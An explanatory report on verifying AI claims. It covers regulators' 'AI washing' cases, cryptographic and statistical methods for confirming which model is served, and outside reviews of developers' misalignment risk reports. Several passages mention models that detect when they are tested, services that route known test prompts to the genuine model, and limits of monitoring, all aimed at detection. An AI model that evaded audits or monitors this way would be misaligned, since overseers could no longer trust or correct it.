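Some companies selling AI have told customers or investors that software did work that people were doing by hand. Customers may not be able to tell from the product, since a completed purchase looks the same whether software or a person filled in the form. Most of the evidence is in the company's costs, staffing and internal messages, and much of what the public has seen of these comes from cases brought by American regulators.

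### How Nate passed an investor's checks

Nate was a New York start-up whose AI was supposed to complete a purchase from any online shop after the user chose an item and tapped once. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, and prosecutors charged him with fraud. In its complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million while contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, placed virtually all the early orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so what follows is the government's account.

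One investor made two sensible checks before putting in $4 million. An employee of the investor successfully bought something through the app, and also asked how often the automation currently failed and a person had to step in. Saniger replied that success ranged from 93 to 97 per cent, looking only at the automation and assuming that Nate's users fairly represented the entire world. His answer gave a rate for a hypothetical set of users instead of the orders Nate was actually processing. A request for the number of orders in the past week, and how many of them had involved a person, would have been harder to dodge.

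The test purchase was also weak evidence. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders quickly. A tester should therefore use accounts that the company can't connect to an investor, a reporter or a regulator.

In June 2021 an employee told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That autumn Nate began completing a significant share of orders with bots, which work only on websites they have been trained on. Saniger had told investors that such bots crash whenever a shop changes its site. So by the end of 2021 the app was partly automated, but apparently still didn't use the AI he had described. A checker should test whether a product is automated separately from whether it uses the AI its maker describes.

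### Signs of hidden human work

Saniger told another investor that an average order took 10 seconds, much less than a person would need. Anyone with the app could have timed a few orders. Response times are one of several signs that outsiders can check, although each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | One request against fifty sent at once | The company has too little computing power |
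| Working hours | Speed on ordinary days against nights and public holidays where the contractors live | The company limits the service when nobody can supervise it |
| Staffing | Growth in job adverts and contractors against growth in orders | The new staff label training data or answer complaints |
| Contractor costs | Hours billed against the hours that the claimed exceptions would take | The contractors also do unrelated work |

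The last comparison is probably the most useful for an investor, who can ask to see the invoices. Suppose a company handles 50,000 orders a month and says that AI completes 95 per cent of them. People would then handle 2,500, which at five minutes each would take about 208 hours. If the contractor bills 4,000 hours, that is enough time to process 48,000 orders by hand. This doesn't prove that people did so, but a company whose AI works should be able to account for the almost 3,800 extra hours.

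A fast response doesn't rule out human work. At some drive-through restaurants, customers had a live conversation with what seemed to be a machine while a person in another country entered the order.

### Which people a rate leaves out

Presto Automation told investors that its drive-through system, Presto Voice, eliminated human order taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95 per cent. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), that rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. In the original version of Presto's technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places including the Philippines and India used the text to enter every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, people still entered about 70 per cent of orders. At its largest customer, Presto used another company's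 technology without making this clear to investors.

Presto Voice did use AI, because speech recognition is AI. The false claim was about the AI's role.

Presto corrected its statements in stages, after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed the off-site workers. In November it said that over 70 per cent of orders needed them. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few pilot locations, and that at most of the others every order needed them. The December filing also gave an average non-intervention rate of 85 per cent. This rate is compatible with the other figures because it covers intervention by different people, but an investor who saw only the 85 per cent would have badly misunderstood the product. An analyst who covered the company's shares learned how much of the work people did only from the November filing.

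Presto's executives had seen the problem much earlier. In January 2023 one of them objected that the company was telling investors about accuracy above 95 per cent "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Outsiders couldn't read that message, but they could have asked Presto what it counted as an intervention and whether that included interventions by all of its own and its contractors' staff.

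### Evidence that must exist before the advert

American advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, calls this a "reasonable basis". Under a policy statement the FTC still applies (FTC, 1984), the amount of evidence needed depends on factors including the type of claim, the cost of testing, the harm if the claim is false and what experts would expect. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have those tests. An advertiser that publishes a claim without evidence breaks the law even if the product turns out to work, although the FTC often does not sue if later evidence proves the claim true.

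This rule makes a checker's job easier. Proving that a product isn't 98 per cent accurate takes a well-designed test, but anybody can ask what test the company had when it first published the figure, who ran it and on what material. An honest company should have a dated report of that test. If the company refuses to answer, or its only report is newer than the advert, the claim deserves much less trust.

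The rule covers only objective claims, not vague praise such as "revolutionary". Only the authorities can force a company to hand over the file, and the FTC makes its requests privately. A public body that is buying AI can ask for the test report before signing, and others might then be able to get the report through an FOI request.

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3 per cent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written something, but that figure came from tests on academic text. The company also said the tool had learned from sources including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested the detector on the marketing copy and other plain text that customers typically submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis.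 They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written passages.

Officials then misdescribed the lower figure. When the FTC announced the settlement, it gave 53 per cent as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the FTC's director of consumer protection, called the tool "no better than a coin flip" and attributed the figure to internal testing, though the students had produced it.

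If the 74.5 per cent overall and the 53.2 per cent on AI text come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly identified nearly 96 per cent of the human texts, since (53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5. Tossing a coin would have wrongly labelled about half of them as AI. The detector was bad at catching AI text but better than chance overall. The FTC didn't need to exaggerate, because 74.5 per cent is already far below 98.3 per cent.

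The FTC says its final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence. Workado must also email customers about the settlement and send the FTC yearly compliance reports.

### Who can get the proof

Subpoenas and criminal investigations can uncover internal messages that nobody else sees. Even employees may not know whether the AI works as claimed. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing Nate's automation rate and justified the secrecy by calling the data a trade secret. An employee who sincerely says the AI works may only be repeating what managers said, so a checker should ask how the employee knows.

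Reporters can be much faster than regulators. The Information, a technology news site, cast doubt on Nate's AI in June 2022, nearly three years before the charges. The article came too late for people who had already invested. Nate failed to complete its next round of fundraising and closed in January 2023.

Investors have the most power before they pay, when they can refuse to invest unless the company shows them its order logs and invoices. If they sue afterwards, they generally have to state specific facts showing that the company's claim was false before they can demand its documents. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined nine rulings on whether such cases could proceed, and in all nine the court dismissed at least part of the case.

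Former employees can provide evidence of whether a product uses AI, if their accounts are precise enough. GigaCloud, an online marketplace company, said that it used complex AI software. Investors alleged that it relied on manual calculations and 100 IT employees. They supported this with accounts from IT and supply chain staff, and were allowed to pursue the claim. Investors also sued Innodata, a data engineering company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Innodata Defeats Investor Suit Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings* (2026), the judge found the former employees' accounts too vague, and they had admitted that at least one of the company's AI products worked. He allowed the investors to try again. Anyone interviewing former staff should therefore ask about tasks, dates and headcounts, as well as their opinion of the AI.

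### Settlements and trials

In March 2024, the SEC brought its first cases over false AI claims, against two investment advisers. As Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) recounts, Delphia said it used AI to predict which companies and trends were about to succeed, and Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC found that these claims were false or misleading and that neither firm had proper procedures for preventing such statements. Another early case concerned Kubient, whose software was supposed to detect fake views of online adverts. Kubient told investors the software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data, but the SEC said it had analysed no actual data.

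| Case | Outcome | Admitted or proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions | Penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 | No; both settled without admitting or denying the findings |
| Presto | An order not to break the law again, with no fine | No; settled on the same terms |
| Workado | An order on future claims | No trial; settled by consent |
| Kubient's former chief executive | A year and a day in prison | Yes; guilty plea |
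| Nate's founder | Civil and criminal cases pending as of June 2026 | Not yet |

The SEC's findings about Presto are detailed and quote the company's own messages, so they are probably right, but no court has tested them. *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that Presto was accused only of negligence and Saniger of deliberate fraud, although the facts were similar. Saniger's alleged efforts to hide the manual work may explain much of the difference.

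Juries convicted two founders of fraud in 2026. Brent Kovar, tried in Nevada, had taken about $24 million from at least 400 investors in a business that he said used AI, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud*. Japheth Dillman, tried in California, had falsely told investors that his cryptocurrency company's automatic trading platform was running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*.

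Neither verdict settles how courts will treat a company like Nate. Prosecutors called Kovar's business a Ponzi scheme, which is a fraud whether or not the software works, and Dillman's case was about whether a platform was running at all. Saniger's trial, if there is one, would be a better test, because Nate had a working service and the dispute is about whether people or software did the work.

Companies can't count on courts to excuse false claims about AI as sales talk. In a 2026 fraud case, a Delaware judge signalled that presenting AI as a working product to attract investment can be fraud if it doesn't work (*Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

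### Whether enforcement is growing

The SEC is bringing fewer cases of all kinds. It filed 456 actions in the year to September 2025, the fewest in at least 20 years according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) reports that this was 22 per cent fewer than the year before, and that the agency closed 1,095 other matters without action. The Brattle Group's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 92 new actions in the next six months. Only five actions in that period were against public companies or their subsidiaries, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* (2026).

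These totals don't show whether cases about AI have also fallen. In 2025 the SEC set up a unit whose work includes AI fraud, and the agency's enforcement director says he is concentrating on basic fraud, which would include lying about a product. But an agency that opens fewer cases will probably miss more false claims.

The FTC has narrowed its approach to AI. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the case had rested on what users might do with the tool. But it has continued to pursue companies for false claims about their own products, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which an AI's mistakes are not deceptive in themselves, but it can be deceptive to mislead people about how likely those mistakes are.

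Several of the FTC's recent cases were mainly about promises of income. Air AI, for example, sold small businesses "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace customer service staff, and the FTC alleged that buyers didn't make the promised profits. The 2026 settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the company and its owners will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest, CFO Dive reports. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) describes a January settlement with another company, Growth Cave.

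The "Active Listening" case is closer to Nate's. A media group and two smaller companies sold a service that they said used AI to target adverts using conversations picked up by people's phones and other devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. Under proposed settlements, the media group will pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. A supplier's invoice would have been the revealing record here, as it might have been at Nate.

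### Robotaxis with remote staff

A robotaxi company may say its cars drive themselves while office staff help cars that get stuck. Whether that is true depends on what people take "drive themselves" to mean. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let investors suing General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, challenge a statement by Cruise's chief executive that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". The court found that a reasonable person could take this to mean no human input at all. It dismissed their challenge to "fully driverless" because the companies had consistently explained that this meant no safety driver in the car and had disclosed the remote operators, Law360 reports.

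That disclosure was enough for the court, but knowing that remote staff exist doesn't tell a checker how much they do. Four facts would help:

- how often staff assist a car, per 1,000 miles, including when they step in without a request;
- whether they can steer the car, or only answer its questions and suggest a route;
- how many staff are on duty and how many cars are on the road at the same moment;
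- what a car does when nobody answers.

The ratio of staff on duty to cars on the road sets an upper limit on human help. If 20 people are on duty for 1,000 cars and each can help one car at a time, the cars can get help for at most 2 per cent of their total time on the road. With 500 people on duty, staff could be steering half the fleet. A company could publish this ratio without revealing anything about its software.

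A low ratio doesn't prove the cars can manage alone, because the 2 per cent may include every difficult junction. The best test would be to switch off remote help on a closed course and count how many trips the cars finish and how many end with a car stopped somewhere dangerous.

The wording of a claim also affects how easily it can be tested. In 2024 a court in California dismissed investors' claims that Tesla had exaggerated its cars' ability to drive without human intervention, because the investors had no specific facts from the time showing that the cars couldn't. One successful trip is enough to make "can drive without intervention" true. "Completes 99 of every 100 trips without intervention" is much easier to test, provided the company, unlike Presto, counts everyone who intervenes.

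### Layoffs attributed to AI

A company that says AI caused its layoffs is claiming that they would not have happened without AI. It may have reason to overstate AI's role, since replacing staff with software can sound better to investors than falling sales. Other companies may have reason not to mention AI, for example if they fear a dispute with the remaining staff.

An investigator can first check whether the system was in live use before managers decided on the cuts. If it wasn't, they may have cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work later. "Because of AI" would then describe their reasoning accurately, but no AI would have replaced anybody yet. The investigator can then check who does the work now. A company that cuts 500 support jobs and hires 450 contractors abroad has mostly moved the work, and its contractor invoices should show this.

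Comparing similar departments can give a rough estimate of AI's share of job losses. Suppose a department that adopted AI shrinks from 400 people to 300, while a similar one without it shrinks from 200 to 160. The second lost 20 per cent of its staff for other reasons. If the first would have lost the same share anyway, AI accounts for about 20 of its 100 job losses. The estimate depends on how similar the departments are, and it will be wrong if the company moved work from one to the other.

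Governments could ask employers about AI on the notices they file before large layoffs. The answers would be the employers' own accounts, so counting them would not reliably measure how many jobs AI had replaced. But each answer would be dated and official, and a checker could compare it with what executives told investors in the same month.

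## Proving that the system in use is the one that was checked

Nate's staff allegedly rushed potential investors' test orders, and software can give testers special treatment automatically. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The regulators' September 2015 notice of violation covered four-cylinder cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

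The AI system in use can differ from the one an auditor examined even if nobody meant to cheat. The agency may have retrained the model since the audit, or a supplier may have updated it overnight. But a seller may also secretly switch to a cheaper model, and some language models can detect when they are being tested. A checker has four main ways to connect the audited system with the one in use, which differ greatly in cost and in whom the checker still has to trust.

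### Publishing a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Suppose a model has only four weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and they are 3, 1, 4 and 2. A toy hash could multiply each weight by its position and add the results, giving 3 + 2 + 12 + 8 = 25. The auditor publishes "25" with the audit report. If the agency later changes the third weight from 4 to 5, the sum becomes 28, and anyone who recalculates it will notice the change.

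This toy hash is easy to match with different weights, since 5, 0, 4 and 2 also give 25. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce a 256-bit code, and nobody has found two different files with the same code. Changing a single weight among billions produces a completely different code.

The auditor should hash the model file together with the settings and thresholds, since an agency can change who gets flagged by adjusting these alone. An inspector can later visit unannounced, hash the files on the live server and compare the codes with the auditor's. A match proves that the files are identical.

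Hashes could also solve a problem with DWP's register entry, which withholds the version of the Universal Credit Advances model. If DWP published a hash of the model with each set of performance figures, readers could tell whether two sets described the same model without learning how it works. However, someone could work out the contents of a very small file from its hash. If the file contained only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, a fraudster could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and showing that number only to inspectors.

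A matching hash doesn't prove that the server uses the file that was hashed. An office could keep the audited model on its disk and load a different one. A changed hash is also hard to interpret, because saving the same model in a new format changes the hash as much as replacing the model does.

### Comparing a service's answers with the original model's

Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model. A seller can save money by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or by answering with a smaller model. Customers see only the output, but they can compare it with output from a copy of the original model.

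Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this by sending the same prompts to a service and to the original model, many times each. To compare two answers, they counted the positions at which both had the same character. They then calculated:

*difference = average match within the original's answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets*

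If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero. If answers within each set match at 12 positions on average but answers from different sets match at only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether chance could explain a difference that large, the researchers repeatedly drew both sets from the original model and recorded the difference each time.

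Audits in summer 2024 compared answers from 31 services, run by nine companies, with those from Meta's published weights for four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave different answers from the published weights: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate.

False alarms are unlikely to explain this result. The researchers set the test to fail an honest service at most 1 per cent of the time, which would mean about 0.3 false alarms among 31 services. In simulations under somewhat easier conditions, the test typically caught 77 per cent of altered models, so the true number was probably higher than 11. These services may have changed a good deal since 2024.

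An honest company's answers might still differ from the original model's because it added a hidden watermark to its text or implemented a setting incorrectly. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and that is an entirely different model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication. The code and a large set of the answers are public, so others can rerun the analysis.

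A seller who substitutes only some answers is harder to catch. If a service substitutes a share *s* of its answers, and a test flags each substituted answer with probability *q*, a tester needs about 3/(*s* × *q*) queries for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small model, replacing it with a heavily quantised copy for some of the answers. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, *q* was 0.42, so about 72 queries would be enough to catch a service that made the substitution 10 per cent of the time. With a prompt that allowed few, *q* was only 0.06, hardly above the test's false-alarm rate of about 0.05, so more queries wouldn't help much.

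Honest services also differ in their settings, such as how much randomness they allow, and a test has to allow for this. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test whose false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 per cent when tried on 26 honest services. It detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. This is good for a test that uses only text. But at a false-alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, a regulator that tested 100 honest services would wrongly suspect about seven, so it should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

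Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well such tests work when sellers try to evade them. One trick, like Volkswagen's, is to recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Testers should therefore write new prompts that look like ordinary customers' requests. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), methods that identify a model from its characteristic style are not a good substitute, because they miss quantised copies.

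All these tests need a trusted original to compare with. If a model's weights are secret, a customer can save today's answers and compare them with next month's. This can reveal a change, but not whether the first version was the advertised one. Changes are easier to detect in a scoring model like those in benefits offices, because it normally gives the same score to the same input. An auditor can save a few hundred test cases with their scores and run them again a year later. If the auditor can rule out a technical fault, even one different score shows that the system has changed.

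### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation is meant to catch an office that hashes one file and runs another. The computer contains a chip in which the manufacturer has put a secret key. As the computer starts, the chip hashes each piece of software, then signs the list of hashes with its key. Somebody elsewhere checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software. The operator can load a different program, but its hash won't match an approved one, and the operator can't sign a false list without the key.

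Apple has used this method at scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish every version of the software that its servers run. Before a phone sends any data, it checks that the server has attested to running one of the published versions. Researchers can examine the published software, for example to see whether it stores people's requests.

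The security firm Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that this gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Users have to trust Apple not to use the keys to approve a server that breaks the company's promises.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the attestation for any component that could leak people's data depends on at least two independent manufacturers. A stolen key or a dishonest employee at one of them should not be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps a ledger of the Google hardware in use, designed so that nobody can alter or delete entries. This answers part of Trail of Bits' objection, at least for the servers at Google. But Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, and publishing that software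 protects people only if somebody competent reads it.

A benefits office could adapt the method by having the chip hash the model file too and saving a signed list of hashes with each decision. Apple's phones can reject a server that fails the check, but a claimant has no such protection, so an auditor would have to check the signatures afterwards.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that attestation moves trust to the chip maker. The maker's keys must stay secret, the chip's built-in software must have no serious flaws, and attackers must not be able to extract secrets by measuring the chip from outside. The method also ties a provider to particular chips.

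### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can link an answer to a particular model without relying on a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, which works much like a hash. It can then send an answer with a proof that a model matching the commitment produces this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

A short proof can cover billions of calculations. The provider's software encodes its record of the calculation as polynomials, which satisfy certain equations only if every step is right. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the checker picks one point at random from *p* possibilities, a false record passes with a probability of at most *d/p*. With a degree of 1,000 and 2¹²⁴ possible points, that is less than one in 10³⁴. The provider must commit to the record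 before it learns which point will be checked. In practice, a hash of the commitment determines the point, so the provider and checker don't need to communicate live. Random masking hides the weights.

Until recently this took too long to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes per token (a word or part of one) to prove the output of a model with 7 billion weights. The latest systems are much faster.

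| System | Largest model in the cited test | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024), measured in 2026 | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

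The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also proposes a much lighter method. Each proof reveals the values along a path through the network instead of covering the whole calculation, and takes about 12 milliseconds to check.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 and described it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same 400-billion-weight model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. The nine seconds in the table is an average. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve works in batches of 24 requests, and a batch would take nearly four minutes at the reported speed.

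Because of the computation this takes, a provider would probably prove only a sample of its answers, and the checker would have to choose the sample after the provider had committed to all of them. If the checker may hold a copy of the weights, other methods need less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It detected every changed model, prompt or level of precision in its tests.

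What a proof covers and what it reveals matter as much as its speed. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting covers the whole reply, but to a looser standard. Sable covers every token, including the random choices among likely words, but each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

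Both systems also prove answers from a rewritten copy of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary calculations on AI chips can give slightly different results from one run to the next. The most likely next token from Sable's copy matched the original model's at 86 per cent of positions in one test, and the match for FlashProve's copy was 91 to 93 per cent. A provider that wants its proofs to apply to the answers customers receive therefore has to serve them the copy.

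Song regards this as a fundamental weakness and proposes checking random parts of the calculation that the provider actually ran, with an allowance for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computing work and still pass. The prototype also took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so it is much further from practical use than FlashProve.

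### Choosing what the auditor sees

An organisation can run the audited model and still mislead an auditor about its results. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) showed, mathematically and in experiments, that an organisation can pick a sample that looks representative and passes a fairness test even though the full data would fail it.

Suppose a benefits office's model wrongly flags 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men. The office gives an auditor the files of 100 women and 100 men, chosen so that each group includes 15 people who were wrongly flagged. Every file is genuine, but the model looks fair. Even an auditor who knew the true rates couldn't be confident that the sample was rigged, because a random sample of 100 women or 100 men could plausibly include 15 who were wrongly flagged.

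With 1,000 files per group, the office's sample would have to contain only 150 wrongly flagged women, when a random sample should contain about 200. The probability of a random sample containing so few is less than one in 10,000. The paper therefore recommends large samples as the most effective defence. It also recommends that auditors choose the cases themselves and keep access to the full data, or at least the right to ask for more. Careful manipulation can still escape detection, especially if the organisation knows which statistical checks the auditor will run, so the auditor shouldn't announce them.

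The office could also number all its decisions for the year and publish a hash of the complete list before the auditor draws random numbers to select cases. If the office removed or edited an awkward case after the draw, the list would no longer match the hash. The hash wouldn't reveal cases left out from the start, so the auditor should also compare the list with payment records.

### When the right program is running

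None of the four methods would have caught Volkswagen. The software on the road was the same as in the laboratory, so its hash would have matched, and a chip could have correctly attested to it. Regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. To catch this kind of cheating, somebody has to read the code or measure what the system does in ordinary use.

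These methods prove which program ran, but not that it was suitable for the job. Rotterdam could have attached a valid proof to every score from its welfare model, and the model would still have treated being a woman as a sign of risk. The proof also would not have covered what a caseworker did with the score.

These methods also cannot rule out the use of a second system. An office might prove that each output of its approved model came from that model, while also using a spreadsheet or a supplier's software to decide whose payments to hold.

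For most public bodies, the simplest method is probably the best value. The body logs a hash of the model and its settings with every decision, and an auditor checks the live server without warning. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for a company that sells answers from a secret model, since its customers can't inspect the server and it wants to keep the weights from competitors.

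## Checking AI developers' claims about safety

A benefits office can compare flagged benefit claims with randomly chosen ones because some people make false claims every week. The developers of the most capable AI models often make safety claims about disasters that have never happened, so there are no past cases to compare. A checker has to rely more on the developer's argument, on smaller incidents that might be warnings, and on the few outsiders who have seen the evidence. The developers' claims still fall into the same five kinds.

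| Typical claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| We have assessed every powerful model in use inside the company | Existence | Computing records of a model that nobody assessed |
| AI helps with our research, but people direct it | Role | Logs of experiments that no person chose or approved |
| The risk of catastrophic harm is low | Performance | Serious incidents; a gap in the argument |
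| We monitor how people use the model | Safeguard | Staged misuse that raises no alarm |
| We can halt training | Safeguard | A trial halt that fails or comes late |
| Outside experts tested the model before release | Safeguard and identity | A released version that differs from the tested one |

Claims about the role an AI plays in a piece of work matter more as AI does more of the developers' own research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including that its model Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. To test that figure, a checker would first need to know what counts as a task, and whether Claude counts as leading one when a person chose the question and approved the result.

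### How much an outside test covers

METR (2026), a research group that assesses the risks of advanced AI, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, then approved the final text.

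METR's assessment was preliminary and dealt with the model's ability to do AI research, so it is no evidence about, for example, whether the model helps people make weapons. A company could still truthfully describe it as independent testing before release. Readers of such a claim should ask how long the testers had, which results they produced themselves and who approved the wording, all of which METR answers in its summary. They should also ask whether the company changed the model after the test, which a hash or attestation could help settle.

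### METR's review of a "low" risk rating

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims. Some are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are about what would happen if a model were misaligned, for example that Anthropic could probably prevent catastrophic harm.

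One of the eight is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four reasons for this, but considers each one alone enough to support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can make a strong case if they are independent. If each one halved the odds of misalignment, the four together would divide them by 16. But if they all depended on the same faulty test, the four together might be little stronger than one.

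Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material the public version omits, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

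METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. If a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its developer will need a new argument to show that a stronger model is safe.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. METR was criticizing the evidence, not claiming that the models were misaligned. But if Anthropic's methods would probably have produced a reassuring result whether or not the risk was higher, that result is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

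Examples in the internal version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these examples, since details of where monitoring fails could help people evade it. But the public version gave readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring. Anthropic could have avoided this by publishing an overall assessment that took the withheld examples into account.

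In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's previous report, about AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and lack of detailed answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating from the report alone, but it agreed because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests of the model.

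The company had not shown that the risk was low, which is what a checker most needs to know. The headline "Independent reviewers agree that the risk is low" would be accurate for either review but would leave this out.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The documentation would ideally be a full safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". A checker therefore shouldn't assume that a document called a safety case meets the standard of those industries.

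### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors joined.

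Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR published its misalignment review five days later, based on work done under the older, narrower terms.

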